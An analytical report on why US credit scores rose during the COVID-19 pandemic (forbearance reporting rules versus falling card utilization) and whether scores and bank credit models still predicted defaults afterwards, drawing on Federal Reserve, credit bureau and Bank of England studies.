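The rule covered relief from 31 January 2020 until 120 days after the national emergency ended or the Act became law, whichever was later. According to *Consumer Reporting FAQs Related to the CARES Act and COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), guidance from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, a lender that had reported a borrower as 30 days late could not move her to 60 days late during the relief or report those months as missed afterwards. A loan modification that resolved the overdue amount could itself make an account current.

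The Act guaranteed relief only on federally backed mortgages and federally held student loans. Lenders could choose whether to offer it on credit cards and car loans, but the same reporting rule applied if they did. The student loan section, reproduced by the consumer-law group NCLC, went further by requiring the government to have each suspended payment reported as if the borrower had made it.

Many mortgage companies were also more generous than the rule required. *What Happens during Mortgage Forbearance?* (2021), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, found that about 8% of the mortgages that entered forbearance by May 2020 were already delinquent. Only about 30% of those kept their delinquent status. Mortgage companies reported the rest as current, sometimes without any payment, while still telling the investors who owned the loans that the borrowers were behind.

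Forbearance could raise credit scores as well as keep them from falling. In *Following Borrowers through Forbearance* (Liberty Street Economics, 2020), New York Fed economists found that delinquent borrowers gained an average of 48 points when lenders changed the status of their mortgages or car loans to current. Borrowers who were already current when they entered forbearance gained nothing on average.

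### The case for card balances

Kowalik and colleagues concluded that falling card utilization was the main reason scores rose. They sorted households into four equal groups by their March score, then compared changes in credit files between March and June 2020 with changes in the same months of 2019.

| Group by March score | Score change, 2019 | Score change, 2020 | Difference | Change in utilization, 2020 |
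|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +7.0 | +14.6 | 7.6 | −5 points |
| Second quarter | −2.0 | +3.6 | 5.6 | −3 points |
| Third quarter | −2.8 | +0.9 | 3.7 | −2 points |
| Highest quarter | −3.3 | −1.7 | 1.6 | 0 |

Households with low scores tend to gain even in an ordinary spring, because some of them are recovering from a temporary setback. Based on the 2019 column, nearly half of the 14.6-point gain in the lowest quarter would probably have happened without the pandemic.

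Across all households, a fall of 10 percentage points in credit utilization was associated with a score about 9 points higher. At that rate, the fall of 5 percentage points among the lowest quarter of households accounts for 4.5 points of their 14.6-point rise in scores, or 31%. The study estimates that utilization explains about 30% of the rise for the lowest tenth of households and 40% to 45% for the rest. Utilization is the largest cause that Kowalik and colleagues measured, but more than half of the rise remains unexplained.

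They also ranked types of debt by how much of the variation in score changes between households each accounted for. Card debt accounted for 20% to 25%, and mortgages, car loans and consumer finance for 2% to 5% each. These figures show why some households gained more than others, but not why the average rose. A new rule that lifted every score by four points, for example, would have raised the average by four points but accounted for none of the variation.

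Balances fell for every group, while card limits rose slightly in the lowest quarter and shrank at the top. Utilization, the share of their limits that people were using, therefore fell because they owed less, not because banks had raised the limits. Spending in lower-income households had returned to its January level by the end of June, yet utilization among low-score households kept falling. Kowalik and colleagues took this as a sign that government money had helped them pay down their cards. The evidence is indirect, because credit files don't record where a payment came from.

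The Boston Fed study used mortgages to test forbearance separately. It identified households whose lenders reported them as current although their mortgage balance had not fallen for three months. It then compared those who paid nothing from March to September with households that kept paying. By September, the non-payers' scores had fallen behind by only 4.8 points in the lowest quartile and 1.5 points in the highest.

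Missing a quarter's mortgage payments lowered the credit scores of households with no other delinquencies by 13.7 points in 2019, but by 0.9 points in 2020. The protection prevented a drop of about 13 points for each of these households, but fewer than 2% of all households were in mortgage forbearance and not paying. Without it, the average score would have been about 0.26 points lower (0.02 × 13), and would still have risen by 4.14 points between March and June instead of 4.4.

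That calculation depends on the 13-point penalty, which looks small compared with FinRegLab's 40 to 100 points for one late account. The 2019 estimate is based on just 1,108 observations and on the assumption that a household missed a payment if its balance did not fall. Some of those households may have been paying, for instance on interest-only loans. If the real penalty were 70 points, mortgage forbearance would account for 1.4 of the 4.4 points, nearly a third.

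### The case for forbearance

Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021) at the Federal Reserve Board reached the opposite conclusion in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*. They attributed the faster decline in the number of low-score borrowers "largely" to forbearance, though they accepted that income support and lower spending had contributed.

Their evidence came from the quarter of borrowers with the lowest scores. Early in the pandemic, this group's recorded delinquency fell sharply on every kind of debt, but most on mortgages and student loans, the two kinds of debt on which the law required relief. Delinquency on cards and car loans crept back up later in 2020, which is consistent with some lenders ending their voluntary relief programs. The group's total balances hardly fell.

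People in the lowest tenth of credit scores before the pandemic were more likely to have mortgages and student loans than people in the lowest tenth afterwards. This is consistent with borrowers who had those loans moving out of the group when their records improved.

This evidence is suggestive, but Goodman and colleagues did not calculate how many points came from forbearance. They acknowledged that card utilization fell among the same borrowers early in the pandemic, which could also have raised their scores. Timing can't separate the effects of forbearance and lower utilization either, because stimulus payments, lockdowns and the first wave of forbearance arrived within weeks of each other.

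### How far both can be right

Both teams used the New York Fed's 5% sample of Equifax credit files, so their disagreement comes from how they analyzed it.

| | Goodman and colleagues | Kowalik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Individuals | Households |
| Period | All of 2020 | March to September 2020 |
| Student loans | Included | Left out |
| Borrowers already delinquent on the loan | Included | Left out of the forbearance test |
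| Method | Trends among low-score borrowers | Regressions and comparison groups |
| Main cause | Forbearance | Card utilization |

Student debt is the largest gap in the Boston Fed's case against forbearance. A later Boston Fed study, *How the Student Loan Payment Pause Affected Borrowers’ Credit Access* (2025), estimated that the pause covered about 38 million people. Each of the three national credit bureaus keeps files on somewhat more than 200 million people, so the pause reached a far larger share of borrowers than the 2% in the mortgage calculation.

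Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the 38 million had been behind on their loans and gained the same 48 points as re-marked mortgage and car borrowers. Spread over 200 million people, their gains would raise the average by 0.9 points, about a fifth of the increase between March and June. The pause would also have prevented new delinquencies, which in normal times pull scores down and offset the gains of people recovering from old ones.

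Student loans can't be the whole explanation. Fortune (2022) reported a New York Fed comparison in which scores also rose for people without student loans, and rose only slightly more for student borrowers in the same income group. Besides cards and forbearance, a drop in new borrowing may also have raised scores. Households took out fewer loans in spring 2020 than a year earlier, and new credit tends to lower a score for a while.

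The two causes also overlap. By March 2021, mortgage borrowers who had used forbearance had cut their card balances by 23%, or about $2,100, according to the New York Fed. Other mortgage borrowers had cut theirs by 15%, or about $900. If some people used the money from skipped mortgage payments to pay off their cards, the Boston Fed's method would attribute the resulting score gain to utilization, even though forbearance made it possible.

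Kowalik and colleagues have the better evidence on the population as a whole, since card balances fell for far more households than received mortgage forbearance. Goodman and colleagues are probably more accurate about people who were already behind on payments in March 2020. Neither study supports attributing most of the rise in the national average score to a single cause.

### What the higher scores concealed

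The credit scores of mortgage borrowers who used forbearance rose by an average of 14 points in the year to March 2021, compared with 7 for borrowers who never used it, according to the New York Fed's *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021). Forbearance users who started below 620 gained an average of 57 points.

The Boston Fed found instead that non-payers fell slightly behind, but it compared only borrowers who had been up to date in March. The New York Fed counted everyone who had used forbearance for at least a month, including delinquent borrowers whose accounts lenders had re-marked as current. If 8% of the group were delinquent, and lenders re-marked 70% of those for a gain of 48 points each, the group's average would rise by 2.7 points. That is over a third of the seven-point gap, though the figures come from slightly different periods. The 30% to 40%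 of borrowers in forbearance who made their payments anyway would also have raised the average.

Scores rose fastest among mortgage borrowers who entered forbearance, although as a group they were not becoming safer to lend to. Their delinquency rate on debts other than mortgages and student loans reached 5.8% in March 2021, one percentage point higher than a year earlier, while the rate for other mortgage borrowers stayed at about 2%.

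The New York Fed's economists warned that scores might become worse at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones, at least for a time. Two people could both have a score of 650 even though one was paying her mortgage and the other had paid nothing for seven months. Scores probably still distinguished between borrowers to some extent. In March 2020, mortgage borrowers who later used forbearance had an average score of 708, compared with 754 for the others. A gain of 14 points for the first group and 7 for the second would have narrowed the gap from 46 points to 39.

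Kowalik was less concerned, saying in the Boston Fed's *Why did credit scores rise for households with low credit ratings* that the relationship between credit cards and credit scores was "the same as pre-COVID". We would expect this if Equifax had not changed its formula, but it doesn't show that a given score still meant the same risk of default.

Lower utilization is a covariate shift if households using 40% of their card limit were as likely to default in 2020 as such households had been before. The reporting rule could instead cause concept drift. "Current" had meant that the borrower was paying, but under the rule it also covered people who weren't, so the same record could mean a higher chance of default than before.

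Developers who test models on these records have had to work around the rule. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) still leaves out every mortgage made from 2017 to 2019, because the period for tracking defaults on those loans runs past the start of the CARES Act rules.

### Lenders did not take the scores at face value

Higher scores did not make it easier for low-score borrowers to get credit in 2020. Goodman and colleagues measured success as the share of people with at least one credit inquiry in the past 12 months who opened a new account in that time. For people in the lowest-scoring quarter, this rate "plunged" early in the pandemic and stayed low, though it recovered somewhat towards the end of the year. Because the 12-month window included months from before the pandemic, the success rate in the worst months was probably lower than the published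 rate.

The measure differs slightly from an approval rate because applicants can turn down offers. Applicants may also have been in worse financial trouble than usual. But banks told the Federal Reserve that they were tightening their standards for consumer loans, which supports the simpler explanation that lenders were turning down a larger share of applicants. Inquiries also fell, so people were asking for less credit.

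FinRegLab described the same caution in May 2020. A growing number of lenders were cutting card limits, closing accounts, refusing to process applications for home equity lines of credit and tightening refinancing standards. The recession would have given lenders reason to do this even if no one had been in forbearance.

Some lenders tried to recover the missing information from codes that mortgage companies could add to a credit file to show that a loan was in forbearance or that a disaster had affected the borrower. FinRegLab heard of lenders rejecting refinancing applications because of these codes, even from people who were making full payments. At least three mortgage companies had reportedly added the forbearance code for customers who had only asked about relief, and in some cases for customers who had not called at all.

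The codes were a poor substitute for payment records. Lenders didn't have to use them, and a code disappeared from the current file once the lender removed it. Many people with a code were still paying, so a lender that rejected all of them would have turned away many reliable borrowers. Ignoring the codes would have meant treating non-payers as if they were paying.

The score developers also handled the codes differently. If an account had only a disaster code, recent VantageScore models ignored its negative payment history while the code was in place, but FICO's did not. A person's score could therefore rise under VantageScore and stay the same under FICO. Goodman and colleagues cautioned that the trend in Equifax scores might not hold for other scores.

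*Consumer Credit Score Dynamics During the COVID-19 Pandemic and the Great Recession* (Zhang and Ding, 2024) found that 22.9% of people with scores below 620 in early 2020 had moved into the 620 to 719 band a year later, compared with 14.6% in the year after the end of 2007. This movement distorts statistics that group borrowers by score band. For example, total debt owed by people with scores below 620 fell in 2020 partly because many people had moved out of that band.

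Card companies did not immediately raise limits for people who moved up from below 620. Between early 2020 and early 2021, their average card limit fell by $347, almost the same as the $336 fall for people who stayed below 620. Over three years, however, limits rose by $2,167 for those who had moved up by early 2023, compared with $561 for those who had not. Zhang and Ding did not try to establish whether higher scores led to higher limits or the reverse. A higher limit raises a score by lowering utilization.

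## Whether credit scores and default models still predicted later losses

Lenders could not properly check the higher scores of 2020 and 2021 until relief had ended and they could see which borrowers kept paying. Scores generally still ranked riskier borrowers below safer ones, although tests on mortgages show that they did so markedly less well in 2020. The risk at a given score was much less stable than the ranking, falling during relief and rising again afterward.

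### Subprime delinquency after scores moved up

In the third quarter of 2023, people with low credit scores were behind on a larger share of their car loans than at any time since 2000. One possible explanation is that inflated scores had misled lenders. Another is score migration, the movement of many borrowers from one score band to another, which changed who counted as a low-score borrower. In *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan and Credit Card Delinquencies*, a Federal Reserve Board note, Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) measured how much migration contributed to the high delinquency rate.

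Driscoll and colleagues called scores below 620 subprime, scores from 620 to 719 near prime, and higher scores prime. During the pandemic, the share of people with subprime scores fell from about 23% to 18%. The subprime delinquency rate for car loans, the share of balances at least 30 days late, rose from 12% at the end of 2019 to 15% in the third quarter of 2023. The researchers then re-sorted the 2023 borrowers by their scores at the end of 2019.

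| Third quarter of 2023 | Delinquent, recent scores | Share of balances, recent scores | Delinquent, 2019 scores | Share of balances, 2019 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans, subprime | 15.2% | 16.9% | 10.4% | 24.0% |
| Car loans, near prime | 2.6% | 28.5% | 2.5% | 31.6% |
| Car loans, prime | 0.3% | 54.6% | 0.4% | 44.4% |
| Cards, subprime | 15.4% | 8.2% | 9.5% | 13.3% |
| Cards, near prime | 5.3% | 30.6% | 4.4% | 34.2% |
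| Cards, prime | 1.0% | 61.2% | 1.4% | 52.4% |

The two subprime rates differ because they cover different groups of borrowers. Subprime borrowers owed $257 billion on cars in 2023, and about $39 billion of that was delinquent. Under the 2019 scores, the subprime group would have owed roughly $365 billion, with about $38 billion delinquent. The delinquent debt is almost the same, but the first rate divides it by a much smaller total because many borrowers who were paying on time had moved out of subprime.

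A high subprime delinquency rate therefore doesn't show that scores had stopped ranking borrowers. If many risky borrowers had moved into the prime group, its delinquency rate should have been higher under the recent scores, but it was lower for both cars and cards. The recent scores also separated out delinquent car debt more precisely. Their subprime group held 17% of balances and about 74% of delinquent debt, compared with 24% of balances and 72% of delinquent debt under the 2019 scores.

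That comparison favors the recent scores, which were a year old, over scores that were nearly four years old. Newer scores should rank people better in any period, so the table can't show whether scores ranked people as well as they had before the pandemic.

The age of the 2019 scores also exaggerates the effect of pandemic migration. Over any four years, some low-score borrowers recover and others with good scores get into trouble, which brings the groups' delinquency rates closer together. This probably explains why the recalculated subprime rate of 10.4% is below the actual 12% of late 2019, even though overall delinquency had risen. Sorting 2019 borrowers by their 2015 scores would show how large this effect normally is. Driscoll and colleagues warned against treating their figure as the "true" subprime rate.

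### People who had recently passed 600

A credit score could rank the whole population well and still understate the risk of people whose scores had just risen. Sánchez and Mori (2023), in *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency*, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis essay, looked at people aged 20 to 64 whose score had been below 600 three years earlier and above 600 one year earlier. For 2022, this meant people with scores below 600 in 2019 and above 600 in 2021.

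The essay compared the share of this group who were at least 60 days behind on a card with the share in the whole population. Before the pandemic the two rates had followed similar patterns. The gap widened after scores surged, and it stayed wider than in the past. Sánchez and Mori concluded that people whose scores improved during the pandemic were less financially stable than people who had made the same improvement in other years, but called the evidence suggestive.

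That caution is justified, because a general rise in delinquency would also widen the gap. If 4% of a risky group and 2% of the population are behind on their cards, and both rates rise by half, the gap grows from two percentage points to three. A stricter test would compare people who had recently passed 600 with people who had the same score all along. Driscoll and colleagues' results for near-prime cardholders are at least consistent with the St. Louis finding. The group's delinquency rate was 5.3% when borrowers were classified by recent scores and 4.4% when they were classified by 2019 scores, as one would expect if people who had moved into the group were riskier than those already in it.

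### Larger car payments and slower write-offs

Score migration can't explain why delinquency rose overall, because the total delinquency rate for car loans is 3.5% whichever scores are used to sort borrowers. Another Federal Reserve Board note, *Rising Auto Loan Delinquencies and High Monthly Payments* (Adams, Bord and Sannoh, 2024), attributed much of the rise to the cost of cars. The average monthly payment on a new car loan rose from $470 in January 2020 to about $600 three years later.

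One study compared borrowers in the same 20-point score band, neighborhood and quarter. A 1% higher payment went with a chance of falling 30 days behind within two years that was about 0.029 percentage points higher. Payments in the sample rose by about 25% between the end of 2019 and the end of 2022, which implies an increase of about 0.7 points in that chance. It actually rose by 1.76 points, from 6.32% to 8.08%, so larger payments account for about 40% of the rise. Most of the increase in payments came from bigger loans. For the average subprime borrower, higher interest rates added only about $15 a month.

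Higher car prices are one reason the same credit score came to mean a higher risk of default. A score summarizes past borrowing and doesn't include the payment on the new loan. When cars cost 30% more, a borrower with a score of 640 takes on a heavier burden than one with the same score did in 2019 and is more likely to default. In drift terms, P(Y|X), the probability of default given the score, has changed, though the ranking of borrowers may not have.

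The 40% is a correlation, and Adams and colleagues had only neighborhood incomes to help separate the effect of a large payment from the effect of being short of money. Some of the unexplained 60% could also come from lenders approving people whose scores overstated their finances. The share of car loan applicants who were turned down fell from 7% in 2018–19 to 5% in 2021–22.

Car prices don't explain the rise in credit card delinquency. *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which households paid down their cards after receiving stimulus money, then gradually built the debt up again. If that also happened after 2020, low card utilization was a weaker sign of safety than usual, because for many people it was temporary. By the first quarter of 2025, delinquency on car loans and credit cards was about the same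 as a year earlier or lower, and the earlier rise in credit scores had been gradually reversing.

In the third quarter of 2025, 1.68% of car loans were nonetheless at least 60 days late, the highest share since 2008, according to the Philadelphia Fed report *Do Recent Auto Loan Delinquency Rates Overstate Borrower Distress?* (Cheney, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). The main reason was that delinquent loans were staying on the books longer. The rate at which subprime borrowers became delinquent for the first time had shown no sustained rise since late 2022. As a simplified example, if 1% of loans become delinquent each quarter and each takes two quarters to resolve, 2% are delinquent at any time. If each takes three quarters, 3% are, even though borrowers are falling behind at the same rate.

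Credit scores predict whether a borrower will fall behind, not how long the lender will then wait before repossessing the car, so the high delinquency rates of 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence that scores were underestimating risk. But the stable inflow dates only from late 2022, so it doesn't rule out a worsening between 2019 and 2022. Over 62% of the car loans in default at the time of the report were made from 2021 to 2023.

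Cheney and colleagues also grouped borrowers by their credit score when they took out the loan. Subprime borrowers held 17% of the accounts but nearly two-thirds of the delinquent ones, so even these older scores still did well at separating riskier borrowers from safer ones.

### What a given score meant

Slides from a July 2020 webinar by FICO (2020) predicted that risk models would "continue to rank order risk" while the odds of default changed across the whole range of scores. In an undated later article on what some lenders called "FICO drift", FICO reported that this had happened. It measured the number of card accounts in good standing for each one that fell 90 days behind within a year. At a given score, this ratio peaked in the first years of the pandemic, when relief held defaults down, and then moved back toward its earlier level.

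FICO sells the scores, so it benefits from concluding that they still rank borrowers. Its evidence is a chart in which the odds of repayment still rise steeply with the score. The article gives no statistic comparing how well the score separated good borrowers from bad ones before and after the pandemic. FICO's admission that the odds of repayment changed is easier to accept, because it is less flattering and fits the Federal Reserve's delinquency data.

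A lender that set its cutoff while defaults were low could face more defaults than it expected once the old odds returned. In a hypothetical example, borrowers who score 680 default at a rate of 3% in 2019 and 1.5% in 2021, while borrowers who score 640 default at 6% in 2019 and 3% in 2021. A lender willing to accept a 3% risk would use the 2021 figures to lower its cutoff from 680 to 640. When default rates return to their 2019 levels, its lowest-scoring customers default at 6%, twice the rate it planned for.

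Car lending after 2020 followed a similar course. In pools of car loans sold to investors, each vintage (loans made in the same period) from 2018 to 2020 performed better than the one before, but losses began to rise with loans made in the second quarter of 2021, according to S&P Global Ratings, quoted in the trade publication Auto Remarketing. Average FICO scores edged up in 2022, so investors could not have predicted the higher losses from the scores alone. Loan terms were also getting longer, which may account for some of the extra losses. From late 2022 lenders raised their minimum FICO scores and tightened other requirements, according to the rating agency Fitch, also quoted by Auto Remarketing. Loans made in 2024 and 2025 performed better.

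Instead of moving the cutoff, a lender can correct the predicted probabilities. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, using loans from the online lender LendingClub. The loans predate the pandemic, but they are a good example of probabilities becoming wrong while the ranking of borrowers stays stable. The models were trained on loans from 2013, when the default rate was 15.6%, and applied to loans from 2016, when it was 23.3%. Adding one constant to every borrower's log-odds of default removed most of the error in the probabilities without changing the order of borrowers.

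The constant comes from the actual default rate of the new loans, which a lender learns only later. In *Validating Consumer Credit Scores in a Time of Extreme Uncertainty*, Experian, one of the three national credit bureaus, suggested checking scores against outcomes after six to twelve months so that lenders could react sooner. These early checks had a serious weakness in 2020 because, as FICO warned in its webinar, payment holidays were "masking" risk over short horizons.

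### A change in outcomes in Brazil

In Brazilian credit records, the link between borrowers' features and late debt payments changed within the first months of the pandemic. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, used Experian data on a million Brazilians from August 2019 to May 2020. They examined how five features, including how punctually people paid their card bills, related to whether each person would be 30 days late on a debt in the following three months.

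Their method rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The total change between two months splits exactly into two parts:

KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X)

The total change combines covariate shift, which is change in borrowers' features, and concept drift, which is change in how those features relate to outcomes. Covariate shift had been growing since the start of the data, well before the virus arrived. From February 2020, when the three-month window for measuring outcomes began to extend into the pandemic, concept drift made up a larger share of the total than before, though not necessarily more than half.

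Maia Polo and colleagues speculated that the cause was relief such as lower interest rates and longer payment periods. That would match the American experience, but they did not test this explanation. Their measure also doesn't show whether defaults became more or less likely, or whether a lender's score would have ranked borrowers less accurately.

### Direct tests of the ranking

Researchers usually measure how well a score ranks borrowers with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. The Gini coefficient, which equals 2 × AUC − 1, rescales the AUC so that guessing is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1.

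A recession can make a credit score worse at ranking borrowers by risk. Albanesi and Vamossy, in *Credit Scores* (2024), tested a widely used US score on a million credit files and found an average AUC of about 85%, which dropped notably during the crisis of 2007 to 2009. Their data end in 2015, so the study doesn't show whether the same thing happened in 2020.

The best pandemic figures from a company that sells credit scores come from VantageScore (2023), which tested its newest score on 15 million credit files from June 2020 to June 2022. The score was still predictive, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.70 for new accounts and 0.77 for existing ones (equivalent to AUCs of 85% and 88.5%).

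It is harder to say whether the score's performance had got worse. VantageScore acknowledged that changes in credit reporting had affected the performance of every model, but did not say by how much, and advised caution in comparing periods. The reporting rule also meant that a borrower who had stopped paying could count as a success for the score. The company's 2021 VantageScore assessment does not cover the first months of the pandemic, because its data ran from February 2018 to February 2020.

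TransUnion, another credit bureau, wrote in a sponsored post in Insurance Journal that its car insurance scores, which predict claims rather than defaults, had stayed "stable and predictive". Its evidence was a chart of the median score for each month, but the median can hold steady even if low scores no longer identify the riskier drivers.

In 2026 the two main score developers were competing over mortgages, and studies disagreed about whose score was better. FICO commissioned Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026). According to FICO's summary, FICO Score 10T ranked borrowers better than VantageScore 4.0 in every year of lending that Milliman examined. A Business Wire press release, *First of Its Kind Independent Study Finds VantageScore 4.0 Produces Superior Mortgage Risk Differentiation*, reported that a Prosperity Now study found VantageScore 4.0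 outperformed FICO, including by 41% in periods of economic stress. Both findings could be right, since the second study compared VantageScore 4.0 with the incumbent FICO score rather than the newer 10T. Neither study shows whether the score it found better ranked borrowers as well in 2020 as in 2019.

Kündig and Sigrist (2024), in *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, followed 538,942 loans bought or guaranteed by Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored mortgage company, and predicted which would fall 90 days behind in each year. Every model's AUC fell considerably in 2020 and then rose again.

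Much of the fall is probably due to how these data record forbearance. Unlike credit bureau files, data for mortgage investors still showed paused loans as behind, so a borrower who paused payments for three months could count as a default. Many of these borrowers had suddenly lost work or were being careful with money, and nothing in their past borrowing would have distinguished them from others. The models ranked people by their risk of an ordinary default, but the recorded defaults now included a great many people who had accepted relief.

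### Dropping, keeping or adjusting 2020 and 2021

Anyone building a new credit model has to decide how to handle records from the pandemic. Breeden (2025), in *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring*, reported that most organizations either left out data from 2020 and 2021 or used it unchanged, and that model validators and bank examiners disagreed about which was right. Leaving the period out removes more than two years of data, because a strict exclusion rule also drops loans made shortly before it.

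Breeden proposed adjusting the data instead. His method separates three influences on default: the age of the loan, a; the calendar month, t; and the vintage, v. He defined default as the first time a borrower falls at least 60 days behind, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Fit the equation log-odds of default = F(a) + G(v) + H(t) to the whole loan history. F shows how risk changes as a loan ages, G how good each vintage was, and H how the economy and relief affected everyone in a given month.
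2. Settle an ambiguity in that equation. Age is always the calendar date minus the vintage date, so the data can't show which of the three is responsible for a steady trend. Breeden assumed that H has no long-run trend.
3. Build a table with one row for each loan in each month, and add F(a) and H(t) to the prediction with their weights fixed at 1.
4. Estimate only the effects of the borrower's and loan's features, such as credit score, debt relative to income and the size of the loan relative to the home's value.

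The last step tests only how well the model distinguishes borrowers who defaulted from others with loans of the same age in the same month. Differences in default rates between months no longer affect the result.

Breeden used 30-year fixed-rate mortgages from Fannie Mae, another government-sponsored mortgage company, and checked the results on Freddie Mac loans. He trained models on two years of lending at a time and tested each on the other periods. These are the Gini coefficients for his logistic regression models on Fannie Mae loans, without and with the adjustment:

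| Trained on | Tested on 2018–19 | Tested on 2020–21 | Tested on 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.46 / 0.73 | 0.54 / 0.52 |
| 2018–19 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.45 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.52 |
| 2020–21 | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.74 | 0.51 / 0.50 |
| 2022–23 | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.42 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.54 |

The unadjusted figures show the same dip and recovery that Kündig and Sigrist found. A model trained on 2016–17 scored 0.59 on the next two years, 0.46 on the pandemic years and 0.54 afterwards. A model trained on 2020–21 scored only 0.47 on that same period, so the first model's age was not the main cause of the dip. The main cause lay in the outcomes or in how the test measured them, and retraining could not have fixed it.

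The adjustment appears to fix the problem, raising the Gini coefficient for 2020–21 by about 0.28. Breeden attributed the gain to better training, in which the model learns lasting differences between borrowers and ignores temporary conditions. But the gain is just as large for the model trained on 2016–17, which used no pandemic data.

The gain more likely came from the test itself. In what he called an "ideal scenario validation", Breeden gave the models the actual value of H for each month, which he had estimated from that same month's defaults. If the Gini coefficient pools loans from different months, identifying the bad months raises it even if the model has no information about the borrowers. In an invented example, 2 of 1,000 loans default in a quiet month and 40 of 1,000 in a bad month. A model that gives every loan in the bad month the same higher risk gets a Gini coefficient of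 0.46. This would not help a lender choose between two applicants in April 2020, because H is the same for both.

The fairer test of the method is whether adjusting the data helps a model trained on the pandemic years predict other years. It did not help logistic regression. The model trained on 2020–21 scored 0.51 on 2022–23 without the adjustment and 0.50 with it. Breeden also tried boosted decision trees, which are more flexible and can more easily pick up patterns peculiar to one period. The adjustment raised their score on the same test from 0.42 to 0.52. But trees trained on 2016–17 without the adjustment scored 0.54, so a lender with enough older data would have done about as well by dropping the pandemic years.

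Adjustment looks most useful for lenders whose records begin in 2020 or shortly before. Breeden wrote that the benefits were larger for cards, car loans and personal loans, but he based this on banks' private data, which others can't check. He works for Deep Future Analytics, which could benefit if lenders adopted such methods, though he declared no conflict of interest.

He rejected the more obvious correction of adding unemployment and similar statistics to the model, because in 2020 unemployment soared while relief kept many borrowers solvent. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* supports his doubts with evidence from an earlier crisis. In that study, models trained on mortgages from the pre-2008 boom ranked crisis-era borrowers less accurately when given two economic series as extra inputs. Using the same series to change how the model weighed a borrower's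 past raised the AUC by 0.006 to 0.013 on Freddie Mac loans. On mortgages made in 2020 and 2021, the gain for Fannie Mae loans was only a quarter to a third of its size in the earlier crisis, and for Freddie Mac loans the method beat only one of the two models it was compared with.

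## What banks told supervisors, and the model adjustments that followed

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their machine learning, and about 35% said their models were performing worse. Regulators had already warned in the spring that banks could not rely on loan-loss models, which estimate future losses on existing loans, without correcting them. These models determine how much money a bank sets aside for bad loans, which affects its profits and how much it can lend, but they don't decide who gets credit.

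### The Bank of England's survey

*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) covers 26 banks, 17 British and nine foreign, which together held around 88% of UK bank assets. The Bank of England received 32 replies but left out six from insurers because they were too few to represent their industry. *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*, an article in the trade publication Central Banking, incorrectly described the sample as 32 UK banks.

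One question covered the opportunities and challenges that the pandemic had created for banks' existing machine learning and other data science applications. Banks rated the effect on each item in a list, which included model performance, staffing and the supply of data. Other questions covered plans and budgets. One figure in the table, the share reporting better performance, comes from the same team's later article, *How Has the Covid-19 Crisis Impacted the Use of Machine Learning* (Bholat, Thew and Gharbawi, 2021).

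| Banks' answers, August 2020 | Share | Approximate number of banks |
|---|---|---|
| Models performed worse | about 35% | 9 |
| Models performed better | 8% | 2 |
| Machine learning more important for future operations | 50% | 13 |
| Machine learning less important | 0% | 0 |
| More applications planned | about 35% | 9 |
| More money or staff for planned applications | 23% | 6 |
| More money or staff for existing applications | 16% | 4 |

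The last column assumes that all 26 banks answered and each counted equally. The best-known result would then come from about nine banks, and one bank more or fewer would change it by almost four percentage points. A foreign bank with a small British business would count as much as the largest high-street lender.

Bholat and colleagues thought the likely cause was large movements in the economy, "such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance", which forced banks to recalibrate both machine-learning and traditional models. The Bank's summary, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?* (2021), attributed the problem to a downturn that nobody could have forecast from economic data or past patterns alone. Both explanations are plausible, but the questionnaire did not ask banks for a cause.

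They also fit credit models better than fraud models, which depend more on how people shop than on the unemployment rate. The survey did not separate the two types, so the 35% doesn't show how many banks had trouble with either type. It also didn't measure what the problem cost, or its size beyond "small" or "large". A bank that had to adjust one model slightly could have given the same answer as one that had to replace several.

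Banks may have understated their problems because the questions came through their supervisors at the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees banks and insurers. Participation was voluntary, and a bank with badly failing models had some reason not to reply.

Half of the banks valued machine learning more, even though a third said it had got worse, because they were using it for different jobs. Customer enquiries had surged, and small firms submitted more than 1.6 million applications for Bounce Back Loans between March and October 2020. The government guaranteed these loans in full, and lenders did not have to check whether applicants were creditworthy. Some banks used machine learning to process the applications faster, which doesn't depend on defaults following their old pattern. Spending did not keep up with banks' enthusiasm, since about as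 many cut resources for existing machine learning projects as increased them.

### Whether banks would have noticed

Some of the 15 or so banks that reported neither better nor worse performance may not have been monitoring their models closely enough to know. In 2021 FICO and the consultancy McKinsey each surveyed organizations that used AI, and both found that most did not regularly monitor their systems after launch, Dave reported. FICO had an interest in the subject, having credited its own monitoring team with its changed fraud cutoff. The surveys were also not specific to banks, which probably monitored their models more closely than most organizations.

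By August 2020, even careful monitoring could not have shown whether credit models still predicted defaults accurately, because lenders had only about five months of pandemic outcomes and payment holidays were holding defaults down. The banks that reported problems had probably noticed implausible predictions or unfamiliar inputs, but had little evidence yet of how many borrowers would eventually default. The Bank concluded that firms needed to monitor and validate models more continuously rather than relying on occasional tests.

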